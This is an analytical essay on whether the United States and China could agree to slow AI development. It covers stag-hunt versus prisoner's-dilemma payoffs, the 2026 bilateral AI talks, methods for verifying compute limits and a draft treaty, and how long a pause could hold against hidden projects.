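Carlsmith thinks people are too quick to see AI development as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A traditional arms race works roughly like this, since extra missiles are useful whether or not the enemy builds more. But if superintelligence, unlike a stockpile of missiles, might turn on the people who built it and kill everyone, then building it first is much less valuable.

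His example has two countries, yours and a rival. If your country rushes to build superintelligence and the rival doesn't, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order that your country leads. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%, and otherwise the world order is somewhere between the two.

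Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on how good these outcomes are, but any reasonable ones will do for illustration. Let a world that you lead be worth 1, a shared order 0.7, a world that the rival leads 0.4, and extinction 0. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of getting there first. Each also thinks its own project is the safer one. At least one of them must be wrong about that, but their choices depend on what they believe. The expected values are then:

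- Neither rushes: 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63
- You rush alone: 0.5 × 1 = 0.50
- The rival rushes alone: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- Both rush: halfway between 0.50 and 0.16, which is 0.33

If the rival holds back, you get 0.63 by holding back and 0.50 by rushing, so holding back is better. If the rival rushes, you get 0.16 by holding back and 0.33 by rushing, so rushing is better. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, while each can catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course on its own.

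Now keep the values and lower the risks, to 5% if you rush alone, 10% if the rival does, and 2% if neither does.

| | Risks of 50%, 60% and 10% | Risks of 5%, 10% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither rushes | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| You rush alone | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| The rival rushes alone | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Both rush | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Best reply if the rival holds back | Hold back | Rush |
| Best reply if the rival rushes | Rush | Rush |

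At the lower risks, a government scores higher by rushing whatever its rival does. If the rival holds back, rushing scores 0.95 and holding back scores 0.69. If the rival rushes, the scores are 0.66 and 0.36. Both sides still slightly prefer mutual restraint (0.69) to mutual racing (0.66), so this is a prisoner's dilemma, which the race objection describes accurately. The two columns differ only in how dangerous the governments believe the technology to be.

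### What a government has to believe

With these values, a government is in a stag hunt only if it thinks rushing carries a risk above 30%. Mutual restraint would be worth only 0.7 even if it removed the danger altogether, so rushing alone would be better at any lower risk. Most experts give lower numbers. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5–10%, and the average was between 15% and 20%. Those estimates are for AI in general, and an all-out race would presumably be riskier. Still, a government with the values above that used these estimates unadjusted would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

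The values are more hawkish than they appear, though. Someone who values a shared order at 0.7 is indifferent between sharing the world for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of leading it and a 30% chance that everyone dies. I doubt many officials would defend that preference in public.

Someone who values the shared order at 0.95 would still accept almost a 5% risk of extinction to lead. But if rushing carries a 10% risk and mutual restraint a 2% risk, even this person gets 0.93 when both sides hold back and 0.90 by rushing. That is again a stag hunt, at a level of risk within the median researcher's range. Treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes a lot about how much governments want to win and how little they fear extinction.

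A stag hunt can still end badly, because each side needs some confidence in the other. In Carlsmith's example, with the original values, holding back is better only if you think the rival is more than about 57% likely to hold back too. If you think a world led by the rival would be as bad as extinction, as Liu's comparison with Hitler almost suggests, the figure rises to about 66%. Inspections could provide some of that confidence, and constant predictions of cheating could destroy it.

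In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a security company, doubted that a slowdown would work because it requires believing that "the other guy is going to slow down too". He was describing a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to slow down if it expects the other to, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which that expectation makes speeding up more tempting.

Even if a rival will race, a country may do better by holding back. Carlsmith notes that a second reckless project may add to the danger from the first, since the two could go wrong for different reasons. Suppose that the failures are fully independent and that humanity survives only if neither project fails. The chance of surviving both is then 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, which makes mutual racing worth 0.14, while holding back against a rival who rushes is worth 0.16. The margin is tiny and full independence is an extreme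 assumption, so this is hardly a basis for policy, but it shows that the step from "they will race" to "we must race" needs an argument.

Carlsmith also cautions that a player who doesn't believe in the risk may rush whatever anyone else does, and may not even want a deal under which everyone slows down. This should worry advocates of restraint more than the prisoner's dilemma does. With no risk of extinction, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0.7, so a deal gains nothing, and any downside to delay makes it worse than mutual racing.

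Confidence about winning has a similar effect. At the lower risks in the table, a government prefers the race to mutual restraint if it thinks its chance of winning is above about 55%. At the higher risks, even a government certain of winning would prefer restraint, because victory is worth only 0.50 to it.

Trump has called fear of AI a hoax and thinks the United States is at least a year ahead, so he seems to match this player on both counts. If so, he isn't in a dilemma he wants to escape, and a better enforcement mechanism would not change his mind, though a change in his view of the danger might.

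Whether China would also slow down if the United States did depends on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. American researchers' fears matter only to the extent that they persuade them.

### What Beijing objected to

The first Chinese reactions to Amodei's September essay were hostile. *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. The next day Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt the global governance of AI. These reactions could easily be taken as a Chinese refusal to slow down.

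But the editorial, as quoted in The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026), complained that the essay was full of provisions for containing China. Amodei's request for chip controls fits that description. Guo also said that all parties should work together on AI. These remarks suggest that China would resent a slowdown that came with tighter export controls, but they are weak evidence about whether it would join one on equal terms.

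That resentment could change the payoffs in the game. If Beijing thinks the "shared" order on offer would really be an American one, and values it at 0.5 instead of 0.7, mutual restraint is worth 0.45 to China, less than the 0.50 it expects from rushing alone. The stag hunt then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even at Carlsmith's alarming levels of risk. Amodei can reply that export controls also make the race harder for China to win. If they cut its chance of winning from a half to a fifth, mutual racing is worth 0.23 to China instead of 0.33, which makes a deal look better by comparison. Both effects are real, and it is hard to say which is larger. But the controls do nothing to convince China that the danger is genuine, and may make it more sceptical. ChinaTalk found commenters on Chinese technology forums dismissing Amodei's talk of major risks as alarmism, and reports that the Chinese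 who know the American AI community best are starting to attribute its motives to anti-Chinese ideology.

Commenters don't make policy. On arriving in Washington that month, Xi Jinping said competition should stay "within bounds" and the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Korea Times' *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi* (2026). A leader could sincerely say both and still keep racing. Trump wrote the same day that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China did too. If he was right about China, neither government was asking the other for a limit.

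### What the two governments agreed in 2026

However, the United States and China agreed in November 2024 not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then settled some of the details with Vice Premier He Lifeng in September. According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, they agreed on an "incident line" for reporting AI accidents, and Bessent wanted to move on to protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers. He mentioned uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. So the two governments did not yet have a shared list of concerns.

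The summit in Washington that week made the arrangement official. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), in The Korea Times, quotes a White House fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Trump told reporters that Saturday that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he wasn't looking to open up American AI to China, which is a problem for any future limit that relies on inspection.

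On 10 November Bessent described what he expected from the next round, to be held in Shenzhen alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. They would also have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

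Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said afterwards, in a television interview, that they had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. This is Bessent's account, and the agreement's effect depends largely on what counts as "major" and "involved". He also said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. On 16 November, days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

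None of these agreements limits the development of AI. Neither government has accepted a cap on training, a waiting period between models, or a level of capability at which its developers must stop. The rule about military operations restricts what armies do with AI, but not how capable companies can make it. Exchanging testing methods doesn't oblige anyone to use them or to withhold a model that fails. On Amodei's ranking, the two governments have reached the easiest kind of agreement, on particular uses, and begun talking about the next easiest, on testing, but they haven't started discussing a speed limit.

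American officials have been inconsistent even about what their own companies should do. In September Bessent said of the AI labs, "They can slow down anytime they want to." In November he said that the labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A company trying to keep that lead could hardly slow down for long.

The talks disprove the crudest version of the race objection, that Washington and Beijing can't agree about AI at all. They are poor evidence on whether either would accept a real limit, because agreements that require so little are attractive to both sides in either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. The talks may be most useful as a way to share information. If a Chinese laboratory had its own version of the Hugging Face break-in and Beijing reported it through the new channel, each government would learn that the other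 had seen the danger at first hand. That could change which of the two games they think they are playing. But the channel could fail the first time it is needed, if officials decide that admitting to an accident is too embarrassing.

### Who should move first?

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle bind the two countries that matter most. But its announced subjects don't include the pace of development. Like the US–China talks, it would mostly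 give governments better information and some shared principles.

Experts disagree about whether steps like these will achieve anything. Strand thinks that restrictions adopted by individual companies or countries will struggle to hold until China, the United States and the major labs all negotiate together. He doesn't rule this out, and points to the nuclear arms race, in which the consequences eventually became serious enough that the rivals had to start talking about limits. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability between the two countries outlast their leaders' personal diplomacy. Carlsmith regards international restraint as the hardest kind, but thinks political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. He also asks what opponents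 would do if humanity needed a slowdown to survive, which some of them admit is possible.

Proposals also differ on whether to slow down first or prepare verification first. The Korea Times piece treats a slowdown as the immediate goal, because it would allow time to build ways of checking for secret development. IFP, an American think tank, would have the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare verification measures, so that governments can slow down if they want to. In a stag hunt, IFP's order makes more sense for any slowdown longer than the American lead, since neither side should hold back until it has good reason to think the other will. For a shorter slowdown, the United States wouldn't have to wait for China.

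## Could anyone check that limits were being kept?

Even if two governments both wanted a limit, each would worry that the other was cheating. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A satellite can photograph a silo, which is large and stays in one place, but a training run uses general-purpose equipment and looks much like any other computation from outside the building. The temptation to cheat is also very strong, because whoever continues in secret while the others pause could take the lead.

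Anthropic doesn't conclude that checking is impossible. It cites the inspections under a 1987 US–Soviet missile treaty as evidence that verification can work, but adds that such systems took decades to build and that the world doesn't have that long. It also distinguishes detecting a violation from the higher standard of verifying compliance.

The comparison with silos applies to detection by an outsider who gets no help. Under a treaty, countries would declare their equipment, let inspectors in, and have to show that they were using the equipment as they had said. The comparison therefore overstates how hard it is to check declared equipment. It is fair for undeclared equipment, so most verification schemes begin by trying to find all of it.

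### Why inspectors would count chips

Frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only supplier of the lithography machines used to print them. A government that wanted a secret supply of chips would have to copy much of this chain. These figures come from a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who also note that China has begun to build its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

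Chips also use a lot of electricity. One H100 draws about as much power as the average American home, and a data centre with 100,000 of them needs roughly 130 megawatts. Satellite images can show the transmission lines and substations that deliver this power. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find any site with more than about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

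In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips rather than looking for big data centres, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A run that needs 100,000 chips could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and a government that had the chips could probably hide all of those sites. But fewer than 20 plants make the leading chips, and an inspector who follows each chip from the plant to its data centre knows which sites to inspect.

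Tracking works much better for new chips than for old ones. Millions of AI chips were in use before anyone tried to track them, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. That is a poor record for American export controls, but a treaty would require the Chinese government to help find such chips, which it had no duty to do under the export controls.

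The old stock is also shrinking as a share of the total, since computing capacity from AI chips has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But a secret project depends on how many chips it has, not on their share of the world's total. Each year without a register adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to find.

### Finding the chips

The simplest tool is a register. Owners report which chips they have and where, and update the entry whenever they sell one. Inspectors then visit and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the register.

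Chips could also report their own location. Servers in known places would send each chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so the method fails if someone extracts the key and uses it to reply from another device. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the keys in current chips are safe from a capable government.

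Inspectors on site could install cameras and watch the entrances to make sure no chips leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency already monitors nuclear facilities this way, with more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. Satellites and electricity records can help find undeclared sites, but they are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from an ordinary one, so they are mainly useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

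### Finding out what the chips are doing

A country could declare all its chips and still use them for a forbidden training run. Inspectors therefore need to tell training apart from inference (running an existing model).

One way to check is for the operator of a data centre to log what its chips compute and save copies of the model at intervals. An inspector picks a short stretch of the log, repeats that computation in a separate data centre that both sides trust, and sees whether the result matches. Repeating a small sample takes far less computing than the original work. The inspector then adds up the confirmed work and compares it with everything the chips could have done in that time.

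Inspectors would have to account for almost all of a large cluster's time to check that a low limit was being kept. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 1.2 days. To rule out one such run, inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the cluster's time in a 30-day month, or more than 99.6% if the operator could spread the run over a year. A higher limit would be easier to check. The same cluster would need about 117 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could rule out a run of that size with almost a third of the year unexplained.

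Another method requires no access to the logs. Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model can run efficiently on dozens or a few hundred. Inspectors could have the chips wired into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups, and use cameras to check whether anyone had changed the cabling. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most effective options if governments need something soon, though better methods of training over slow connections would weaken it.

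### Asking the people

A secret project also needs researchers, technicians and suppliers, and any of them might reveal it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical researchers, and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Inspectors could interview many of them. Governments could promise asylum to whistleblowers and their families, which would matter most to people in countries where informing on the state is dangerous.

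Spies and financial investigators could also look for a secret project. No single method has to catch every violation, because a violator would have to evade every method. A project that satellites missed might still be discovered because an engineer resigned.

### High, Medium and Low

Scher and Thiergart rate dozens of these methods for feasibility. "High" means they know of no major technological obstacle. "Medium" means the method needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the method is a very difficult technical project or particularly hard to get politicians to accept. They also estimate how long each method would take to design and put in place, and a method rated High can still take years if it depends on new hardware.

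| Method | Rating | Lead time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their owners | High | Under 1 year | Finding the chips already in use |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year | AI data centres look like other data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | High | Under 1 year | People must be willing to talk |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years | Training methods may adapt |
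| Location checks by timed signals | High | 2–4 years | Protecting the chip's secret key |
| Repeating samples of logged work | Medium | 1–5 years | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years | Both sides must trust the device |
| Blocking the operations used in training | Low | 2–15 years | May be impossible |

All these estimates assume that governments around the world want verification about as badly as the United States wanted security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the ratings, which they made quickly. But they also make one pessimistic assumption, that the cheat is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks.

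The ratings assume political will, so they measure whether a method would work if governments seriously tried it, not whether governments will try. A prediction that China will never admit foreign inspectors may therefore be right even if inspections are rated High, and several High ratings are no reason to expect a treaty. The Low rating is less helpful because it mixes political obstacles with technical ones.

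Scher and Thiergart think that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to very soon, but also that the vast majority of verification methods need years of research first. Countries can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. Most of what governments could do within a year involves people, such as inspectors in data centres and interviews with staff, while the devices that would let countries check from a distance are years away. An early treaty would therefore have to be intrusive. Research on verification would make a later treaty less intrusive, and so less dependent on extraordinary political will.

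That research was going slowly. When Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty in late 2025, they knew of no significant progress on secure chips since a report from the previous year, so they reused its estimate of two to five years. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to help build verification systems, but in May its co-founder Jack Clark had said, according to To Vima, that AI capable of building its successors could arrive within two years. If Clark is right, the first agreement would probably have to rely on inspectors and cameras.

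However, governments may not need to be certain that a rival is keeping to the limits. In Carlsmith's stag hunt, with the values used earlier, a country does better by holding back once it is about 57% confident that its rival will too. Real governments would surely want more confidence than that before relying on a treaty for their security. But rejecting verification because some cheating might go unnoticed means demanding a higher standard than the game requires.

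### A complete draft

The treaty by Scher and colleagues, presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, shows how these methods could be combined. Aaron Scher is the lead author of both the treaty and the survey, so the two works are not independent, and his institute wants a halt.

The United States and China would start as the only members of an executive council, and each could veto any decision. A technical body beneath it would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Other countries would have a strong reason to join, because members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders without special permission.

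By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP and published many of them for anyone to download. Since nobody could recall those models, the treaty would let people keep using them but ban further training of them beyond 10^23 FLOP.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into a declared site. With only 16 H100s, a forbidden training run would take two years. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. But in an appendix, Scher and colleagues expect countries to register clusters of 100 chips only by about day 100, and clusters of 16 in the second year. By that schedule, the 120-day deadline is unrealistic for the smallest clusters.

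The treaty would restrict research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, training across scattered sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to penalise violations, and American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

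A member that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. If the executive council agreed unanimously, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. As the treaty is drafted, the United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would alarm the other country, which would still have its own spies and satellites. But the gap is serious, because the treaty's most important purpose is to detect a secret project in one of those two countries.

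For violations that come to light, the penalties begin with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities.

Scher and colleagues propose reaching this agreement in stages. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would make a joint declaration, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The second stage would add secure lines between officials, yearly confidential reports on the most consequential AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would then test verification methods while they negotiated the limits, and the full treaty would take effect only after that. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in 2026 resembles one item from the second stage, but neither government has promised notice of training runs.

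### Is it too extreme?

The drafters know the plan looks extreme, and they admit it would give up useful technology, end the American lead and risk leaking secrets. They defend it mainly by pointing to the size of the danger. They argue that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that governments already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

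They also argue that developers could get around a milder plan. Limiting only chips would still let developers make progress with better algorithms, and voluntary registration would leave each side assuming that the other was hiding something. Waiting is risky because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and once a dangerous model exists, inspectors have to monitor its use as well as the training of new ones.

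The treaty's proponents respond to the charge that it would help authoritarians by arguing that the current path is worse. They think a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and that one to ten people might then control it.

These replies are persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence may come soon and developers don't know how to make it safe. A reader who puts the risk at one in 10,000 would find the treaty's burdens absurd. The reply about authoritarianism also compares the treaty with an almost unregulated race, though governments could choose something in between. But this dispute is mostly about whether the treaty is worth its burdens, not whether it would work.

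### What is harder to watch than a chip

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on chips, which inspectors can count. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice a big research project that uses many people and many chips. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers with ordinary computers, and they suggest few ways to detect such work beyond interviews and whistleblowers. A ban on research would probably still slow the field a great deal, since most scientists want to publish, keep their jobs and obey the law, but it couldn't be relied on to stop a small team with state backing.

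The work that AI models do may be an even bigger problem. In August 2025, the drafters thought it wasn't obvious that ordinary use of the models of the time could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. That assumption is now harder to defend. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own systems. In one experiment, a team of Claude agents working on an open problem in AI safety closed 97% of a performance gap. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the same gap in about a week. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents had designed every experiment themselves.

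If existing models can do AI research, then both a halt and Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement have to control what those models work on. Inspectors would have to know where every copy was running and roughly what it was doing.

Scher and Thiergart suggest confining a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to one or a few heavily guarded data centres. They rate this Medium, with a lead time of one to five years. It can't work for a model that has been publicly available to download.

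### Secrets

In 2020 the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued that arms control is so rare because the monitoring needed to convince each side that the other is complying also reveals things that an enemy could use in an attack. If inspections that would reassure one side would endanger the other, the two may go on arming even though both would prefer a deal. Their examples include Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War.

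This problem is severe for AI. To repeat a sample of logged work, inspectors need the model's code and weights, which Scher and Thiergart think a government might one day guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They hope that a trusted data centre could check the log and report only whether it was accurate. But both countries would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the centre's chips, and there is little precedent for that. Counting chips and filming cables reveals much less, which is another reason to begin with those methods.

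Military and intelligence data centres are the hardest to check. Under the draft treaty, the most sensitive sites could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. Governments would probably insist on something like this, but the sites where a government could most easily hide a violation would then get the least inspection. Even inspections of ordinary commercial sites would be difficult to negotiate, given President Trump's reluctance to open up American AI to China.

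### How much surveillance?

Some people would object to the checks even if they worked perfectly. Under the draft treaty, governments would monitor where AI researchers work, question them about their projects and punish them for forbidden discoveries. US courts might strike this down. A 1946 law makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether that is constitutional. It might have done so in 1979, but the government dropped the case.

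Scher and colleagues would stop the research that makes small computing clusters dangerous. They accept this intrusion to avoid a worse one. If training methods kept improving, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and say that it would be wrong to try. A long halt therefore involves either policing what scientists study or monitoring a growing share of the world's computers.

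An agreement that only slowed the leading developers would require much less checking because, as Scher and Thiergart point out, the most capable models usually come from whoever has the most chips. In the best case, inspectors could concentrate on roughly the 50 largest data centres in the world and leave hobbyists and universities alone. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would probably have to watch many more sites, especially over time.

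## Could a pause last, and how would it end?

Even if inspectors could find nearly every large data centre on the day a pause began, the pause might not last long. Sceptics expect secret projects to gradually catch up with the most advanced systems built before the pause, or a new government to withdraw and restart the competition. Others fear that the pause would never end, because nobody could prove that resuming development was safe.

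### How soon could a hidden project catch up?

A pause leaks mainly through algorithmic progress. Suppose it halves the compute needed for a given performance every h months. A project with a fraction f of the leader's compute then matches a paused leader after

time to catch up = h × log₂(1/f)

A project with a tenth of the compute needs about 3.3 halvings in the compute required to catch up, and one with a hundredth needs about 6.6. Carlsmith uses a halving time of roughly 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At 8 months per halving, the first project would catch up in about 27 months and the second in about 53.

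A newer paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimates slightly faster algorithmic progress of about 3.5 times a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability halves every 6.6 months. It starts from the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete, works out how much extra compute would have produced that growth with unchanged methods, and subtracts the extra compute that developers actually used. The estimate includes improvements made after a model's main training, but a crucial step relies on data from only two families of models.

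| Compute needed halves every | Project with 10% of the leader's compute | Project with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 17 months | 33 months |
| 6.6 months (newer estimate) | 22 months | 44 months |
| 8 months (Ho and colleagues) | 27 months | 53 months |
| 14 months | 47 months | 93 months |
| 24 months (if a pause cut the rate to a third) | 80 months | 159 months |

The formula slightly overestimates how long a pause would hold back a hidden project, because the project can also train for longer. Suppose the leader's last training run took three months. With a tenth of the chips, the same run would take 30 months. A project that spent 11 months improving its methods and then trained for 11 or 12 months would finish in under 23 months. If it waited the full 27 months and then trained for three, it would need about 30.

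A pause might slow algorithmic progress, since fewer people would be working on AI and they would have less compute for experiments. Carlsmith expects this, though he adds that AI systems doing the research could speed it up instead. Some evidence suggests that small projects would benefit less from new methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. These gains grow with the size of the training run. For very small runs of 10^16 operations, the total gain might be only twentyfold, less than the gain from better hardware.

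This is reassuring about hobbyists, but much less so about a state with a tenth of the leader's chips, whose training runs would be vastly larger than a hobbyist's. If most progress comes from rare discoveries, the average rate is also a poor guide to how much progress would happen during any particular pause. A hidden project might make little progress for three years and then make a discovery as important as the transformer.

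Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled compute could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous systems for at least a few years, especially if it tightened the limits as methods improved. He considers algorithmic progress a serious and perhaps fatal obstacle to a pause lasting decades. Algorithmic progress is therefore a strong objection to an open-ended halt but a weak one to a two-year pause.

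### A pause with a planned end

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, has designed a plan around these limits. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world would be ready for it. The group's *AI 2040* presents the proposal, Plan A, as a detailed story about what governments should do. It assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030.

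Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They trace about 98.5% of existing AI chips through sales records and move them to data centres that both countries can audit. Companies keep developing AI under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise at the same rate. In 2035 the two countries pause development at about the level of the best human experts. They then set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment in guarded data centres, and restart development around 2040.

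The planners chose a limited pause because they expect a permanent one to fail. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the American-Russian arms treaties, which held for decades but expired in 2026. The untraced 1.5% of chips also limit how long the pause can last. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage through recursive self-improvement.

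By the formula above, a project with 1.5% of the leader's compute would catch up in about four years. The two figures measure different things, since matching a frozen model is easier than building a decisively better one, and Plan A also restricts research on algorithms. Even so, relying on a decade is optimistic. In a discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter asks what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the restricted methods. According to the post, the team's members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

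### A clock on the agreement

A hidden project is less dangerous if the other country discovers it in time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests whether two rivals would pay for enough monitoring to make timely discovery likely.

In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the pause gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't find out in time. If the rival does, it restarts its own programme and both get 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches about 32%, because its expected payoff (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2) is then roughly 2.5, the same as for pausing.

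Cheating has to be discovered before the cheat catches up with the leader. The weaker country starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because most of its early progress comes from copying and there is less to copy as the gap closes. However, the supply of compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme launched a year in would catch up in 8.6 months, and one launched after two years would take 5.7 months.

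Inspectors then have less time to detect cheating, so they need to look harder, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. At Gan's assumed price, monitoring exceeds that limit once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, in month 18.9 of the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
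|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Plan A's pause would have to last 60 months. The 31.8 months in the table is not quite a breaking point, because Gan assumes a three-year pause, and by then the planned restart would come before a cheater could catch up. But if the pause were extended, the same trend would reach the limit after roughly three years. Plan A also makes the two countries more alike by raising their ceilings together, and countries that are nearly equal have less time to respond. If even a six-month lead were decisive, two equal countries could not start an agreement on Gan's terms.

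But the payoffs and prices are invented, and Gan doesn't offer the dates as forecasts. Under Plan A, inspectors would have six years to make monitoring cheaper before the pause began. They would also track new chips from the factory, so a secret project's supply of chips would not keep doubling. A government could get far more compute by throwing out the inspectors and seizing its own declared data centres, but everyone would know at once.

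Gan also assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, the countries would pay for monitoring only to maintain their trust in each other, however long the pause lasted. But deterring a country from cheating is easier than stopping it. With a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

### Who approves the next step?

Suppose the pause holds and American researchers believe they can now build a more capable system safely. Somebody has to check whether they are right. Carlsmith expects checks within one country to work much as they do for aircraft, where a company shows its evidence to a regulator that keeps the company's secrets and has no product of its own to promote.

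The same arrangement is harder between rivals because the evidence that a system is safe may include the methods used to build it. The United States would suspect any international body with Chinese staff of passing those methods to Beijing, and China would have the same suspicion about American staff. If either side also had a hidden project, each approval could give that project better methods and shorten the next pause.

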